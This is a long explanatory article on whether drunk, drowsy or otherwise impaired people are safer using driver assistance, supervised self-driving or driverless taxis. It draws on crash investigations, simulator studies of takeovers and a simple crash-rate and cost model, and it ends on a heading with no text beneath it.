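*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further fatal crashes in the United States in which federal filings list Tesla's assistance as engaged. Nobody can turn that count into a crash rate without knowing how far people drove with the system on. The public versions of the filings are redacted, so it is also hard to judge whether the system caused the crashes.

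### How often drivers have to step in

For someone unfit to supervise, the most useful figure would be how often the system makes a mistake that only the driver can correct, but good public figures are scarce. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* says recent work by the motoring organisation AAA suggests drivers still have to step in regularly in real traffic, but the article gives no rate.

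Tesla began rolling out version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its most advanced Level 2 system, in November 2026. Tesla claims in the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), that a new component improves the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that Tesla hasn't explained how it calculated this figure.

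Even if the claim is right, a driver can't work out from it how often she would still have to intervene. Suppose, for illustration, that the old version required a critical intervention every 100 miles. The new version would require one every 2,500 miles, or about a 1 in 250 chance on a ten-mile trip. Not every missed intervention would cause a crash, but that is still a high risk for someone who plans to sleep. If the old version required one every 10,000 miles, the new version's chance on the same trip would be 1 in 25,000.

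### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. The system relies entirely on cameras. Separate software is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver, but the agency suspects that it often fails.

In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

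NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) links nine crashes to the suspected defect, including one that killed a pedestrian in November 2023. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its cameras' view was impaired or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records show further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reports that NHTSA is checking whether six more crashes are related.

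Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare, but in March NHTSA didn't know which cars had it.

NHTSA thinks Tesla may have missed some crashes because of gaps in how the company labelled its data, so the true number among the 3.2 million cars could be higher than nine. The agency doesn't know how many crashes human drivers would have had in the same glare or fog, so the investigation can't establish whether the system is worse than a person in these conditions. But it suggests that drivers can't count on a warning when the system stops seeing properly.

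Glare is a particular problem for supervised driving because it affects the driver as well as the cameras. Suppose the cameras miss one pedestrian in 100 and the driver misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If low sun or oncoming headlights cause all the mistakes, the driver may miss every pedestrian that the cameras miss, which is one in 100. A driver who switches the system on because she can't see past the headlights may therefore be relying on it when its cameras are least reliable.

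### Cameras, radar and lidar in the dark

The investigation may not cover darkness on its own. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and notes in a footnote that headlights may clear darkness, just as wipers may clear rain. The nine crashes are therefore poor evidence that Tesla's system drives badly on a clear night.

A camera, like an eye, depends on light from the scene. At night, most of that light comes from headlights and street lamps, and a pedestrian in black clothes reflects little of it. Lidar doesn't need headlights because it sends out pulses of laser light and measures how long they take to return. But dark surfaces return a weaker signal, and fog and dust scatter the pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better and aren't affected by darkness or glare, but it produces a coarser picture, so it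 is worse at telling a pedestrian from other objects.

Waymo's taxis combine cameras, radar and lidar, so that one sensor can detect what another misses. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that the cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than useful information. Even if that is true on a clear day, it may not be true in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", along with figures for how far the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

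A machine could drive more safely than a person at night even if it saw no further, because it may react sooner. A driver travelling at 60 km/h who first sees a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 45 metres to stop, so she hits him. A system that saw him at the same distance and braked after half a second would need about 28 metres and would stop just in time. If the system first saw him at 14 metres, roughly the distance at which drivers recognised someone in black in the headlight experiment, it would also hit him unless it had been driving more slowly.

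## What happens when the person supervising the system is impaired?

People with a BAC of 0.08% take longer than sober people to take over from an automated system and control the car less well afterwards. Drowsy people may respond to an alarm as quickly as alert ones but steer too sharply, and people who wake from established sleep do considerably worse. Automation can also make the person supervising it drowsy, so a tired driver who switches it on for help may become less able to supervise it.

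### The steps of a takeover

To take over from the system, the driver has to notice that she is needed, look at the road, understand what is happening, and steer or brake. A delay at any step leaves less time for the rest.

A Level 3 car helps the driver notice a problem by sounding an alarm or showing a message, but a Level 2 driver may have to notice it unaided. Someone driving manually brakes when she sees a stopped lorry, but someone supervising the system may wait to see whether the car brakes first. In a small simulator study by Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka, drivers who trusted the system more at that moment braked later.

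Alcohol seems to impair every step, although nearly all the evidence comes from manual driving. *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Cha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 articles. In one experiment, people who had been drinking took longer to respond to arrows on a screen in the car, whether the driving was easy or demanding, so they would probably also be slow to notice a takeover message. In two eye-tracking studies, drinkers looked at fewer places and looked at each for longer, so they might miss something at the edge of the road.

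There is less evidence about how alcohol affects understanding, but Dong and colleagues attribute some drunk drivers' speeding to poor judgement of speed. Drivers who have been drinking also tend to brake late and press the pedal harder to compensate. Some experiments found that they steer too sharply when avoiding hazards.

Sleepiness can prevent a driver from taking over, because she can't see a hazard or a message on a screen with her eyes closed. An alarm may get her attention, but she still has to work out what is happening. A driver with poor night vision may hear the alarm and look up at once, but still be unable to make out the pedestrian the car has failed to detect.

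### Taking over after drinking

Wiedemann and colleagues (2018) directly tested how drivers take over after drinking, in an experiment included in the review by Dong and colleagues. Thirty-six drivers used a Level 3 system in a realistic simulator, and the researchers compared a placebo with BACs of 0.05% and 0.08%. The drives included seven takeover events based on real situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time, the car said "take over" and displayed a message with a picture of hands grabbing a steering wheel.

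At a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, drivers took longer to resume driving, and several measures of their steering and speed control got worse. At 0.05%, fewer measures looked worse, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. An experiment with 36 people could easily miss a modest effect, so the 0.05% result doesn't show that taking over at that level is safe.

A delayed reaction matters more when the driver gets less warning. Suppose a driver needs two seconds to start steering or braking when sober, and three after drinking. Drinking would cut the time she has left to avoid an obstacle from 13 seconds to 12 if she gets 15 seconds' warning, and from three seconds to two if she gets only five. At 110 km/h, the car would travel about 31 metres closer to the obstacle in that extra second.

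The woman at the party has a BAC of 0.10%, which is above the highest level in the experiment, and she has also been awake for 18 hours. Her car's Level 2 assistance might not ask her to take over. Supervising it takes divided attention, which alcohol impaired at 0.02% in the experiment by Jongen and colleagues. Alcohol could therefore impair a driver's ability to watch for the system's mistakes at a lower BAC than it impairs their ability to respond to a loud request.

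Dong and colleagues count Berthelon and Gineyt (2014) as a second study of alcohol and automated driving, but it probably wasn't about automated cars. Its title refers to "automated and controlled driving performances", and psychologists often contrast automatic skills, which need little attention, with controlled ones, which need more. The study's main result also suggests that people were steering, because the cars weaved most at a BAC of 0.08%, and the driver's BAC would have made no difference to the weaving if a machine had been steering. That would leave Wiedemann's experiment as the only one on the subject in the review, whose searches ended in September 2021.

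In Berthelon and Gineyt's experiment, alcohol affected weaving more clearly than braking times or crashes in sudden emergencies. A lane-keeping system would therefore take over the part of driving that alcohol most clearly impaired. But the driver would still have to handle emergencies that the system couldn't, and Wiedemann's results suggest that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% would be slower to respond.

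### Too little to do

People can get tired when a task demands too much of them, but they can also lose alertness when they have too little to do, which researchers call passive fatigue. This is a particular problem with automation because it removes most of the work of driving but still requires the driver to be ready. *Drowsiness in conditional automation* (Goncalves, Happee and Bengler, 2016) describes earlier research in which people who had used automation became less engaged in driving and then responded more slowly to a critical event.

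Most of this research uses simulators, where people may get bored partly because nothing can hurt them. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect in a real car on a test track in Stuttgart. The 23 participants, none of whom had used an automated car before, each spent 17 minutes driving manually, 17 supervising the car at Level 2 and 17 riding at Level 3, in an order that varied between people. The car went round a two-kilometre loop at up to 50 km/h while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity.

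After the Level 3 ride, people rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on the nine-point Karolinska scale than after driving manually. Brain recordings also showed more frontal alpha activity (8 to 12 cycles per second), which tends to increase with fatigue. The differences were small, but the rides were short.

Sleepiness did not clearly differ between Level 2 and manual driving. According to the paper's abstract, people were also sleepier at Level 3 than at Level 2, but the detailed results show a significant difference only between Level 3 and manual driving. Supervising may have kept people alert because it was new to them, or 17 minutes may have been too short for them to get bored. Figalová and colleagues note that earlier research, mostly on Level 2, did find that automation makes drivers drowsier.

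A second task, such as reading or watching a film, can help keep people awake. Goncalves and colleagues cite an experiment in which people more often yawned or closed their eyes for several seconds when they had to supervise the car than when they could use a screen. Level 3 allows this kind of activity, but a tired person supervising a Level 2 car has little to do and isn't allowed to do anything else.

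### Drowsy drivers and sudden obstacles

Goncalves and colleagues made people drowsy to test how passive fatigue affects a takeover. Fifteen volunteers came to a simulator between 2 and 4 pm, after lunch and without coffee or energy drinks that day. The researchers excluded anyone who had slept badly in the previous two days. The car drove itself along a straight, empty motorway with no trees or billboards, and the volunteers pressed a key whenever they felt sleepier. When someone reached 5 on the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale, an obstacle appeared in the lane. The system sounded an alarm about five seconds before the car would have hit it, then immediately switched itself off.

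On average, people reached 5 in about 13 minutes, although the time varied widely. Another 16 people met the same obstacle after three minutes of automated driving, while still alert.

| | Alert group | Drowsy group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to intervene | 1.81 seconds | 1.87 seconds |
| Average peak sideways acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| Average time with eyelids closed (PERCLOS) | 3% | 5% |
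| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

The drowsy group intervened almost as quickly but swerved about twice as hard. This did no harm on an empty simulated road, but on a real motorway it could cause a collision with a car in the next lane. Eyelid closure did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, so a camera that looked only for drooping eyelids might have missed these drivers' drowsiness.

The swerving result needs to be replicated. The researchers compared the groups on five measures of the takeover, and only this one differed significantly (p = 0.02). With five comparisons, a stricter threshold of 0.01 would be appropriate, which this result does not meet. The drowsy group had also used the automation for longer, so they may have lost their feel for the steering as well as their alertness.

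Other studies have produced mixed results on how much drowsiness affects takeovers. Wörle and Metz, in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, cite two in which fatigue or sleepiness made takeovers worse and one in which fatigue had no effect. Goncalves and colleagues suggest that drivers in their experiment reacted quickly because they had an alarm and had been drowsy for only a short time. Drivers in some earlier studies had spent 35 to 50 minutes in monotonous conditions, and some had to identify the danger without a warning, as a Level 2 driver might have to.

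### Waking up to take over

Someone who has fallen asleep also has to wake up before she can take over, and she may be groggy for a while afterwards. This grogginess, called sleep inertia, depends on how deeply and how long she slept, how much sleep she had already missed and the time of day.

The evidence is fairly consistent that people drive worse after being woken from established sleep (stage N2, which is deeper than the light dozing of stage N1). Wörle and Metz summarise earlier experiments in which people woken from N2 did considerably worse at taking over from the automated system and at driving manually afterwards. In another study, short naps made no measurable difference, but a driver who dozes off can't choose to wake before reaching N2.

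Wörle and Metz's own data come from a simulator study of how people's behaviour changes as they get used to Level 3. Thirty people each took six drives of 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers told them, in the words of German law, that they could turn their attention away from the traffic but had to stay alert enough to take over. The system gave them 15 seconds' notice to take over for roadworks, heavy rain or the end of the motorway. Two drives were deliberately dull, and one of these began at 6 am after no more than four hours' sleep.

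The researchers had not expected anyone using Level 3 to sleep, but scalp electrodes confirmed that 14 of the 30 did at least once during the two dull drives. When the system signalled people to take over in heavy rain on the early-morning drive, 13 were asleep and 15 awake. Observers rated each takeover from video.

| State when the request came | Small imperfections only | Errors |
|---|---|---|
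| Awake | 4 | 11 |
| Asleep | 8 | 5 |

The people who had been asleep did no worse than the others and appeared to do better. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, and people who wake easily may have been more willing to nap. One participant was a paramedic used to being woken for emergencies. The people who stayed awake were also badly short of sleep and may have been struggling to keep their eyes open. At the motorway exit later in the drive, observers recorded errors in 25 of the 27 takeovers they rated, including all four by people who had been asleep.

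These results don't contradict the evidence on sleep inertia, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to sleep or stay awake. They suggest that some people can cope with a simple takeover after sleeping if given 15 seconds. In the experiment by Goncalves and colleagues, someone who took ten seconds to wake up and understand the situation would already have hit the obstacle.

### Sleeping on purpose

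Some people fall asleep in an automated car despite trying to stay awake, but others plan to sleep. After their first drive, Wörle and Metz asked people how often they would sleep if their own car had the system. Seventeen of the 30 said they would sleep at least "very infrequently". Twelve of these 17 slept during the dull drives, compared with two of the 13 who said they never would.

Of the 17, eleven knew that sleeping wasn't allowed, three thought it was and three weren't sure. Sleeping at Level 3 is misuse whether or not the person knows the rule, because she can't do her part of the job while asleep. A clearer manual might stop people who don't know the rule, but it wouldn't stop those who sleep despite knowing it.

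A driver who knows she isn't allowed to sleep may still overtrust the system and think it will cope if she does. People who were willing to sleep did trust the system more, on average. But later interviews with 22 of the participants suggest that overtrust wasn't the whole explanation. Seven said they would sleep. Only one of the 22 clearly said that a person could respond properly after sleeping, three said it depended on how deep the sleep was, and the rest said it wasn't possible. So at least three of the seven were willing to sleep even though they didn't think they could take over properly afterwards.

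One person with children at home saw the car as a place to catch up on sleep. Others said they would wait to sleep until they knew the system and the route, or until there wasn't much traffic. A long run of uneventful trips could therefore encourage people to sleep, although it would reveal little about how they would cope with a rare emergency.

The participants might be more careful on a real motorway, because nobody can get hurt in a simulator and the system they had used worked perfectly apart from its planned requests. But in an earlier study that Wörle and Metz cite, eight of 30 people fell asleep while using a Level 3 system in a real car on a test track.

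### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The findings are unusually detailed because the car recorded what the system was doing and where the driver was looking.

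The driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and doing no more than 64 mph. The car's data confirmed that it had been in hands-free mode, but showed a speed of 72 mph. The limit through the roadworks was 45 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the crash.

Investigators had to estimate her BAC, because the hospital didn't take a sample until three and a half hours after the crash. The alcohol level in her blood serum, the liquid part of blood, was 0.126%. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so they divided by 1.2, which gives 0.105%. They then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated, at 0.01 to 0.025 points an hour:

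0.105 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14% and 0.105 + 3.5 × 0.025 = 0.19%

The estimate assumes that her body had absorbed all the alcohol by the time of the crash. She had also used cannabis, which may slow that absorption. A blood test found THC, but the investigators couldn't tell how recently she had taken it.

The in-car camera recorded the driver's eyes as facing forward for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone between the steering wheel and the road. The system had warned her once for looking away, 26 seconds before impact, but it couldn't distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in her view of the road.

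The NTSB concluded that she failed to respond because of a combination of alcohol and possibly cannabis, likely phone use, overreliance on the automation, and speed. How much each contributed is unclear. The road layout gave a clear view of the stopped cars for about five seconds at her speed, or eight at the speed limit. But a car ahead of her swerved round them shortly before the crash and may have hidden them for part of that time. That car's driver then lost control and hit the barriers, so the situation may have been difficult even for an attentive driver.

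The same report describes a similar crash eight days earlier in San Antonio, Texas, where another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 mph, killing the other car's driver. Police saw no sign that the Ford's driver was drunk. He had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station, and watched the road for only about one of the last five seconds. A sober supervisor can fail in much the same way, which makes it harder to know whether the Philadelphia driver would have responded if she hadn't been drinking.

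The evidence also doesn't establish overtrust in either case. The NTSB inferred overreliance in Philadelphia from the driver's behavior, but its investigators couldn't interview her and didn't know how familiar she was with the system. She may have believed that the car would stop for anything in its way, or been too drunk or distracted to think about it. Newsday reported that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date.

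### Sleeping and drunk drivers in 2026

Other cases rest on weaker evidence. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit the back of a parked patrol car while officers were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. According to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*, two officers inside the patrol car were seriously injured, and two behind it ran clear. The driver, who investigators said was not drunk, told them he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Dashcam video confirms the collision, but the claim that the system was on came from the driver.

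On 19 November 2026, a Tesla hit two lit arrow boards directing traffic around roadworks on Interstate 70 in Vigo County, Indiana. Nobody was hurt. Construction Equipment's *Drunk Driver Puts Tesla in Self-Driving Mode, Hits Arrow Boards* (2026) reports that the driver's BAC was 0.14% and that police found the car had been in self-driving mode. The article doesn't explain how police established this or which of Tesla's systems the car was using.

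An automated system that was on during a crash may not have been controlling the car. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that, according to the NTSB, the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The report doesn't suggest that the driver was impaired, but the case shows why investigators need to check how the driver used the pedals and steering as well as whether the system was on.

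Drivers may also give a false or mistaken account. A driver who has just crashed has a reason to blame the software, and one who was drunk or asleep may not remember which systems she had switched on. The car's data could show what was on, but the NTSB found that American rules don't require cars to record what a Level 2 system was doing, and that police often can't access the data that do exist.

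These cases can't show how often impaired people crash while using automation. Trips in which the car gets a drunk driver home safely don't make the news, and nobody knows how many there are. The count of crashes is also incomplete, because carmakers learn of some crashes from the driver, and a driver who had been drinking would have good reason not to report one. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, and it learned of at least 16 of them from the driver or the driver's representative.

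## When is handing over the safer choice?

An impaired person is safer in a driverless taxi with a record like Waymo's than at the wheel. Driver assistance that she has to supervise makes her safer only if she can still catch enough of the system's mistakes, and researchers haven't yet measured how well impaired people do this. A simple model shows what determines whether handing over is safer and what she loses by misjudging her own state.

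### Three crash rates

If a sober, rested driver crashes at rate *H* and impairment multiplies that rate by *k*, an impaired person who drives herself crashes at rate *H* × *k*. A driverless car crashes at its own rate, *A*. With supervised assistance, the crash rate is *f* × *q*, where *f* is the number of times per million miles that the system meets a situation it would turn into a crash, and *q* is the probability that the supervisor fails to prevent that crash.

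driving herself = *H* × *k*

driverless car = *A*

supervised assistance = *f* × *q*

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses the same product for test cars with a safety driver.

As an illustration, suppose *H* is 1, *k* is 4 and *f* is 100, with all rates per million miles. A sober supervisor who misses one dangerous situation in 200 (*q* = 0.005) has a crash rate of 0.5, half her rate when driving without assistance. An impaired person driving without assistance has a crash rate of 4. If she switches the assistance on, her rate depends on how many dangerous situations she misses.

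| Supervisor's chance of missing a dangerous situation (*q*) | Crash rate with assistance | Compared with driving impaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | Half |
| 0.04 | 4 | The same |
| 0.05 | 5 | 25% higher |

So a supervisor who still catches 19 out of 20 dangerous situations would be safer with the assistance off. In this example, assistance helps an impaired person as long as impairment raises *q* less than eightfold. The limit is eight because impairment makes her four times as likely to crash when she drives herself, and assistance halves the crash rate of sober people. If assistance made no difference to sober people, the limit would be four.

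An *H* of 1 is a reasonable order of magnitude for police-reported crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American average, which includes drunk and tired drivers, at about 2.1 crashes per million miles. The Elvik figures used earlier for the ten-mile trip are more than ten times as high, probably because they include many minor crashes.

*A* depends on the company running the service. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles. That is 17.5 per million miles, about eight times the average for American drivers. The comparison is harsh on Tesla because companies have to report even minor crashes. If ordinary people would have reported only 22% of these crashes, the share IIHS found in its own sample, the rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, almost the same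 as that of the impaired driver in the example. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of *A*, because 14 crashes are too few and some of the cars had a human safety monitor on board.

The model also leaves out crashes that the supervisor causes, for example by swerving when the car was driving safely. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller rule for choosing between a person and a machine, which counts false alarms as well as misses and considers how serious each is and how often failures occur. Someone who is drunk or has just woken up may be prone to both kinds of mistake, so *f* × *q* probably understates her risk.

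### What sober drivers' crash records can't show

A crash record built up by sober supervisors gives only the product *f* × *q*. Very different systems can have the same product.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations per million miles (*f*) | 100 | 2 |
| Sober supervisor's chance of missing one (*q*) | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Crash rate with a sober supervisor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crash rate with a sleeping supervisor (*q* = 1) | 100 | 2 |

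Sober buyers would see no difference between System X and System Y, but someone who fell asleep would be 50 times as likely to crash with System X.

Koopman and Osyk argue that supervising gets harder as systems improve, so a sober supervisor who misses a quarter of the dangerous situations may not be unusually careless. A driver who hasn't had to step in for months has little reason to keep watching closely. If an update to System X cut *f* from 100 to 10, but the supervisor relaxed so much that *q* rose from 0.005 to 0.06, the crash rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

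Tesla's executives have claimed that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that one mismatch alone had inflated the claimed advantage threefold. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag, but it compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Even a correct figure would leave out the mistakes that drivers caught in time. Former Tesla employees told Reuters they had watched clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the system had failed to recognise pedestrians in crossings. Reuters didn't see the clips, and the accounts can't show how often this happens.

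People can't learn much about *f* from their own uneventful trips. According to Futurism's *Man Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel While FSD Tesla Cruises the Streets*, police in Vacaville, California, stopped a Tesla after another motorist reported it, found a man slumped in the driver's seat among pizza and wine, and arrested him for driving under the influence of alcohol and marijuana. The car had apparently avoided a crash until then. But with System X, a sleeping person would complete 999 of every 1,000 ten-mile trips without a crash, while running 25 times the risk of an impaired driver who stayed awake and steered.

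### What misjudging yourself costs

Suppose a crash does $200,000 of harm on average. Over ten miles, each additional crash per million miles then adds $2 of expected harm. If the driverless taxi has a crash rate of 0.5, the safety benefit of taking it instead of driving is:

value of the ride = $2 × (*k* − 0.5)

Someone who believes her *k* is 1.5 values the ride at $2, so she refuses a $5 fare and drives. If her *k* is really 4, the ride is worth $7 and she has made a mistake. The break-even value of *k* is 3, so a wrong estimate changes her decision only if the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of 3. Someone who thinks her *k* is 3.5 when it is 10 still takes the taxi. If she believes her *k* is 4 when it is 1.5, she makes the opposite mistake and pays $5 for a ride worth $2.

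Most ten-mile taxi rides cost far more than $5. A $25 ride is worth the money only if *k* is above 13. For this calculation, *k* should be the increase in expected harm. Using the increase in the number of crashes instead would seem to favour driving home after four drinks. At a BAC of 0.10%, the earlier estimates of 5.6 for any crash and about 20 for a serious one put the value of the ride between about $10 and $39. The true value is probably nearer the higher end, since serious crashes do most of the harm.

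### Correcting an unreliable self-estimate

A person who can't fully trust her sense of her own state can average it with an estimate based on facts, such as how much she has drunk, how long she has been awake and what time it is. Elvik's formula for drivers' crash records works in a similar way, by pulling each driver's count towards the group mean. Because *k* is a multiplier, the average works best on a logarithmic scale:

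log *k* = *w* × log(estimate from feeling) + (1 − *w*) × log(estimate from facts)

The weight *w* on her feeling runs from 0, where only the facts count, to 1, where only the feeling counts. If errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the best weight is the error variance of the facts divided by the sum of both error variances. For example, if the typical error in her feeling is about 1.7 times the typical error in the facts, *w* is about a quarter.

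The woman at the party has a BAC of 0.10%, which suggests a multiplier of about 4, roughly the middle of the published estimates. Her short sleep suggests another of about 1.5. Multiplying them gives a *k* of 6, although this assumes that drinking and tiredness act independently. She might feel only slightly impaired and guess that *k* is 1.5. If her guess gets a quarter of the weight, her corrected estimate is 4.2, and the $5 taxi is worth taking. If her guess and the calculated figure get equal weight, the estimate is 3, and taking the taxi is no better or worse than taking her own car.

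Before averaging, she should correct any consistent bias. Ben's guesses would deserve a lot of weight once he had doubled them. Ann's guess never changes, so it would deserve none.

How far drivers should trust their own sense of impairment also depends on the kind of impairment. After one long day, feeling sleepy is a fair guide. After two weeks of short nights, or while blood alcohol is falling, the feeling fades faster than the impairment, so drivers should give more weight to the facts. For someone with poor night vision, the useful facts are their age and their results on tests in dim light and glare.

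Feeling fine is usually weak evidence that a person is fit to drive. In the Iowa simulator, drivers showed moderate or high eye closure almost as often when they felt alert as they did overall.

If the woman waits until 3 am, her BAC will have fallen to about 0.04% and she may feel nearly sober. But she will have been awake for 21 hours and will be driving at the time of night when sleepiness does the most harm.

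### All the options, and everyone on the road

The same illustrative numbers give an expected harm for each way of getting home, and for staying.

| Option | Crash rate per million miles | Expected harm over ten miles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise the assistance, *q* = 0.05 | 5 | $10 |
| Drive herself, *k* = 4 | 4 | $8 |
| Supervise the assistance, *q* = 0.02 | 2 | $4 |
| Ride with a sober, rested driver | 1 | $2 |
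| Take a driverless taxi | 0.5 | $1 |
| Sleep on the sofa | 0 | $0 |

With a $5 fare, the driverless taxi costs her $6 in total, so it is better than driving. But if getting home tonight is worth less than $6 to her, sleeping on the sofa is better still, though driving home sober in the morning would add about $2 of expected harm to that option. If the taxi drives three miles empty to collect her, it exposes other people to 13 miles of risk. She may also have to make another trip the next day to fetch her car.

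All these figures include harm to everyone, but the person choosing may think only of herself. If half the harm from a crash falls on other people, the taxi is worth $3.50 to her. She would then refuse the $5 fare even if she knew that her *k* was 4, so judging her own state more accurately wouldn't be enough to make her take the taxi.

Levitt and Porter (2001), in *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, used fatal two-car crashes to estimate how much danger drunk drivers pose to others. If drunk and sober drivers meet at random, the numbers of drunk–drunk, drunk–sober and sober–sober crashes can be used to calculate both how common drunk drivers are and how much more dangerous they are. They found that legally drunk drivers were 13 times as dangerous as sober ones. Levitt told HealthDay (2001) that driving five miles drunk exposes other people to as much risk as driving 65 miles sober.

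Levitt and Porter put the cost to others at 30 cents a mile or more, which is at least $3 for her ten-mile trip home from the party. The figure would be higher in today's dollars and with a higher value placed on a life. They also calculated that a fine of $8,000 per arrest would make drunk drivers pay for the harm they cause, which implies about one arrest for every 27,000 miles driven drunk. If an arrest cost the woman $10,000, the expected penalty for her trip would be about $3.75. Together with the $3.50, that comes to about $7.25, so the $5 taxi would be worth taking even if she cared only about herself.

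These risks change over time. *Drinking-and-driving in the United States*, which applies the same method to data up to 2017, found that drinking drivers' relative risk (*k*) had risen while the harm they did to others (*H* × *k*) had fallen. The study suggests that driving had become safer for everyone, but had improved less for people who had been drinking. *k* can therefore rise even while drunk driving becomes less deadly, if sober driving improves faster.

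Total harm can also hide who suffers it. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle should lower total risk without shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A lane-keeping system might stop many drunk drivers from running off the road but fail to detect pedestrians in glare. Total harm could then fall while pedestrians became less safe, even though they had no say in whether the driver switched the system on.

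### Does assistance reduce harm or invite more trips?

The case for assistance is strongest for impaired people who will drive whatever anyone tells them. With *q* at 0.02, switching it on would halve their crash rate. It could help even more if the driver fell asleep, because an ordinary car soon leaves its lane when nobody steers. *Autonomous vehicles and drunk driving*, a blog post that quotes an article at length, describes a Florida woman who fell asleep in her Tesla with a blood alcohol level more than twice the legal limit. When she didn't respond to its warnings, the car stopped in the middle of the interstate. That was dangerous for the traffic behind her, but probably less dangerous than continuing at motorway speed with nobody steering.

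William White, a police lieutenant in Austin, argues in the same post that drunk drivers who use assistance are just as dangerous as those who steer for themselves. He suspects that they rely on the car and stop paying attention. In the model, his view implies that *q* is near the break-even point. He may be right, but a police officer sees the trips that go wrong and doesn't know how many go well.

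The dispute over older drivers is similar. Osmonbekov describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman who uses Full Self-Driving to visit her family, and quotes Elon Musk's claim that the system offers "safer mobility for senior citizens". Tesla's instructions still require her to watch the road. A lawyer quoted in the article objects that the people who would benefit most are often the least able to supervise. He has an interest in the argument because he represents people injured in crashes, but his point is sound. Poor eyesight and slow reactions raise both *k* and *q*, and assistance helps only if *k* rises enough to offset the rise in *q*.

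Even if assistance makes each impaired trip safer, it could do harm by encouraging more of them. A driver who would have stayed the night may decide that the car can get her home. With *q* at 0.02, assistance lowers the crash rate from 4 to 2 for someone who would have driven drunk anyway and raises it from 0 to 2 for someone who would have stayed put, so one new trip cancels the benefit from one existing trip. With *q* at 0.03, the benefit per existing trip is 1 and the harm per new trip is 3, so one new trip cancels the benefit from three existing trips. New trips can also have value, as the 93-year-old's visits to her grandchildren do, but that is harder to argue for a drunk person who has somewhere to sleep.

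Research on other ways of getting home suggests that people drink a little more when they have a safer option, but that fewer may die on the roads. In *Do ridesharing services increase alcohol consumption?*, Teltser and Burgdorf (2021) compared American cities before and after Uber's taxi-like service arrived, and found that it was associated with 3.6% more drinks on each day that people drank. Public Health Post's *I'll Call the Uber* gives the increase in total drinks as 5.4%, and notes an earlier finding that the service reduced road deaths in California by 3.6%.

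In *One for the Road*, Jackson and Owens found that late-night trains had little overall effect on drink-driving arrests or on fatal crashes involving alcohol. But where bars were within walking distance of a station, drink-driving arrests fell and other alcohol-related arrests rose.

Drinking more because the car has driver assistance would do more harm than drinking more because there is a taxi or train home, since the drinker still has to supervise the car and will do it worse. The increase in drinking might also differ, because people know that a taxi will get them home legally, while supervising a Tesla drunk can still lead to an arrest. But if assistance keeps the car steady enough to avoid police attention, it could weaken that deterrent.

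### Measurements that would settle the dispute

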